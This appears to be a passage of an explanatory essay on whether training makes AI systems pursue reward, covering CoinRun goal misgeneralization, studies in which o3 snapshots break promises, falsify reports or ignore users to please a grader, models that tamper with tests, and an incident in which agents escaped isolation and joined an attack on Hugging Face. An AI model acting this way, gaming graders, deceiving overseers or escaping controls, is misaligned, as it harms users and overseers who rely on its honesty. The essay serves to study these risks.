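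The original agent had two parts. An actor chose the moves, and a critic estimated how much reward was still to come, which helped to train the actor. Because the critic was trained to predict reward, it is the obvious place to look for a representation of reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned to track the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which are different proxies for reaching the coin.

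This is an example of step 5 of the argument from evolution in a system small enough to examine in detail. Langosco and colleagues also compare their results to evolution, noting that people care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that agents can achieve more often. In another of their games, the agent learned a proxy of the second kind. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

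But training gave the CoinRun agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end, because both earned the same reward. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere even if the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game, where an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

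The agent also had no concept of a reward. It saw only the game's pixels, so it couldn't want reward as such, just as people before 1964 couldn't want inclusive fitness as such. CoinRun therefore confirms that training can fail to instill its objective, but it doesn't show what happens when the system understands how its training works.

The CoinRun agent also scored badly on the very reward it had trained on. The evidence from language models mostly concerns high scores.

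### A model that learned 52 facts about graders

In a 2025 auditing exercise, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective by teaching it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The model then acted on those beliefs. Teams of auditors tried to find out what it was doing, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, later looked for traces of such beliefs without asking a model about them. They ran the model and a copy from before the extra training on the same ordinary text, noted which tokens the training had made more likely at each position, and counted which of these came up most often. A model trained heavily on text about baking, for instance, may give "cake" a slightly higher probability even in an article about something else. One pass turned up words related to about a third of the hidden preferences.

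The exercise shows that a model can learn about a grader from text and then act on what it learned. Because the researchers chose the beliefs and set out to produce the behaviour, the exercise doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models that nobody had deliberately taught to please a grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that writes good code out of habit is not a reward-seeker, even if it scores well.

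A reward-seeker and a model that tries to do the task well behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the reward and the task. They couldn't simply describe one in the prompt, because models may recognize it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style the users wanted.

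The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further to predict thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In one experiment, the documents described an OpenAI grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. Neither set described an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' preferences do.

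An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preferences at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favors comprehensions, inferred that the leadership did too, and started using them. Giving two parties opposite preferences removes most of this problem.

To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The test identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

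They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or European law. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, so it is unlikely that the later snapshots were merely better at remembering documents. But the growth was uneven, and it was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

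Coding style choices, such as whether to use a list comprehension, harm nobody, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the difference between the two rates in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which the researchers also used for the coding styles because rates near 0 or 1 have little room to move.

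| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot broke its promise almost as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards finishing, which suggests that the model already expected its grader to be like that. On a second task, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to finish, the late snapshot again responded much more strongly than the early one.

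In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late snapshot noted that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and it broke the promise.

This is good evidence that the late snapshot represented its grader and used that representation to choose what to do. It doesn't show that the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

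A more innocent possibility is that o3 took the grader as the best evidence of what OpenAI wants. An employee who hears the chief executive praise honesty, but sees bonuses go to people who hit their targets, may similarly conclude that the company really wants the targets. o3 would still have broken its promise, but because it misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, not because it was indifferent. The researchers compared the grader with only a few other parties, so they can't rule out that the model was serving one they left out.

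Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, that result would be hard to interpret.

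### Training that rewards cheating

The same team tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with a flawed reward. The models earned reward whenever their code passed the tests, and they learned to pass by tampering with the tests. This behaviour, called reward hacking, could come from a narrow habit as easily as from an interest in reward. Suppose the tomato robot picks up red plastic balls because red things have always earned it points. If it learned that the counter now gives more points for yellow things, it would keep picking up red balls, whereas a robot that cared about points would switch to yellow.

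The models switched between comprehensions and loops depending on which the documents said the grader favoured. For gpt-oss-120b, this information shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before the flawed training and by 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so a habit of tampering would not explain the change. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster, which fits its larger shift.

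Højmark and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which rewarding models for open cheating made them misbehave in situations unlike those they were trained on. Changing the prompts to ask for something closer to the rewarded behaviour reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. So it seems to matter whether the model detects a conflict between what earns reward and what its developers want.

### Graders and rewards inside the network

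All these experiments infer a representation from behaviour. Anthropic has looked for one directly in its Claude models, and Højmark and colleagues summarize the results. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and the difference grew over training. Pushing the model's internal state away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

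The last result is the most important because it comes from an intervention. Still, it doesn't show what the model's motive was. The intervention may simply have made the model worse at the work, or the model may have been using its knowledge of the grader to understand an ambiguous task.

Xu and colleagues, who found the value neurons that predict whether a model will solve a problem, also found a small group of neurons that track changes in the model's chance of success as it reasons. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. To estimate the chance of success, they cut the model's reasoning into paragraphs and let the model finish the solution several times from the end of each one. If the chance rises from 30% to 80% over a paragraph, the change is +0.5. If it then falls to 20%, the change is −0.6. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked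 when the model found the crucial step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the activity dipped exactly where the model made a logical error.

The two groups of neurons seem connected. Setting the value neurons in earlier layers to zero stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from tracking the changes, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

But in this study, an estimate of the reward was also an estimate of being right. Researchers could separate the two by using problems with a wrong answer key, letting the model find out about the error, and checking whether the neurons' activity matches the key or the correct answer. Until someone does this, we can conclude from the neurons that models estimate how well they are doing, but not whether they are estimating the grader's verdict or their success at the task.

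### Reasoning about the score

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes discuss their graders. OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased during ability-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, and that the increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. OpenAI calls this metagaming, meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

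Two snapshots of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking. Their final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. In one task, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user.

A sceptical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the metagaming researchers' statements that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training and that metagaming does no harm in itself. The reply also reviews their transcripts. In one, o3 answers a question from a collection that tests whether models understand their own situation, and such questions are hard to answer well without thinking about the test. Transcripts like this one show that a model has learned about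 grading. The odd number is better evidence that grading motivates it, because the model gave up what the user had asked for.

An incident during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 had more serious consequences. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they could not pass honestly.

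The agents were wrong about what the scorer checked, and they planned around the check they imagined. A habit that reward had merely reinforced would not depend on a mistaken belief about the scorer. But some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the group could learn more. An agent that wanted only its own score would not do this unless it thought its score was already lost, as some of these agents did. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the enormous record, so the account of the agents' motives is provisional.

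### What a reward-seeker would want

A model could cheat because it wants reward, because it wants to appear successful, or because it has picked up a bad coding habit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that people seldom separate reward hacking from the motives behind it. Observers who see a model cheat often conclude that it wants reward.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research divides the possibilities further in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. He uses "fitness" for whatever leads training to preserve a pattern of behaviour, so a fitness-seeker is an AI that pursues its own selection or something that closely leads to it. The standard example wants a high total reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. But reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to its return, the rewards that come after it, with later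 ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the tomato robot can pick a tomato now for one point, or open a gate that leads to three points two steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, opening the gate has a return of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1. A robot whose goal is the highest return on its present action picks the tomato, while one whose goal is the highest total reward opens the gate. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. If that reward isn't discounted, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

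Mallen's third kind of AI wants to remain in use. If a tomato robot of this kind expected growers to scrap any robot they caught collecting the plastic balls, it would leave the balls alone, even though they earn points. It would give up reward to influence what later robots do. This is the nearest machine equivalent of a person who wants inclusive fitness, because it wants its own pattern to survive.

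Mallen has two reasons for thinking such motives plausible. First, each is a simple goal that works across every kind of training task. Second, none of them requires an extra step that schemers need. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later, so it has to keep reminding itself why it is cooperating. That reminder may fade away if training never uses it. Mallen also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, since a messy collection of drives, like the one humans ended up with, might score equally well.

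Mallen introduced the term in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which defines a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern that favours actions believed to lead to high reward. The definition describes only inputs and outputs, so an AI could satisfy it without the explicit representation that Yudkowsky mentions in item 16. Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, require the model to represent its grader.

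Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of present systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The incoherence is plausible, since the late snapshot of o3 kept its promise in 13% of runs even when it had read that its grader wanted the task finished.

### Two ways to read the evidence

On one reading, these results count against Yudkowsky. Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 increasingly concerned with its grader. That concern is much closer to the source of its reward than a taste for sugar is to inclusive fitness. When the late snapshot read forged documents about its grader, the rate at which it broke promises moved by 78 points, much as Anders would change his plans for a family if he were fooled by a forged study of how to leave more descendants.

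This reading is also limited because the documents were forged. No actual grader had the preferences they described, so the model was following its beliefs about a grader and not the reward signal used to train it. The experiment also did not test the model in conditions very different from training. Højmark and colleagues chose coding tasks partly because developers train models heavily on them, and they warn that a model may think about graders in those tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their results are evidence against the view that training never produces anything close to pursuit of the reward. The results are compatible with item 16 as a claim about the exact loss, and they provide little evidence about how often training will produce such a motive in other systems.

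Pessimists can read the same evidence as confirming a different fear. In item 19, which MIRI kept in its edition of the list, Yudkowsky argues that rewards and loss functions can at best make a system care about its reward and its sense data, and that nobody knows how to use them to make it care about particular things in the world beyond. A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a test, even though it believes its developers wouldn't want that, fits this description well. But items 16 and 19 together cover both a system that doesn't end up pursuing its reward and one that does. The human case leads us to expect the first, so a model that pursues its grader's approval is not further evidence for the argument from evolution.

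The two outcomes also need different fixes. Developers could fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in a few training levels, because the agent then lost reward whenever it ran past the coin. They can't fix a model that pursues its grader's approval in the same way, because that approval is the reward in training. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly scores as well as a model with the intended goal. Better graders would stop training from favouring the reward-seeker, but they would not remove one that already existed.

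A model that pursues a grader's approval becomes unpredictable when no grader is present, because that approval is then undefined, much as a loss is without a label. Redwood Research suggests that the model might act as though it were still in training, or that developers might keep grading it while it works.

Mallen thinks the danger Yudkowsky describes in item 18 depends partly on how long the AI thinks its episode lasts. An AI that gets its reward after an hour's work probably has no time to overpower anyone first, but if it treats months of work as one episode, seizing control could become the best way to secure a high score. He expects developers to see strong signs of trouble before a reward-seeker becomes dangerous, partly because it would have little reason to wait. Developers could test for reward-seeking by giving the AI real control over its own training inside a sealed environment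 and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But the AI might not believe the offer, and if developers trained it to pass the test, it might learn only to distrust such offers.
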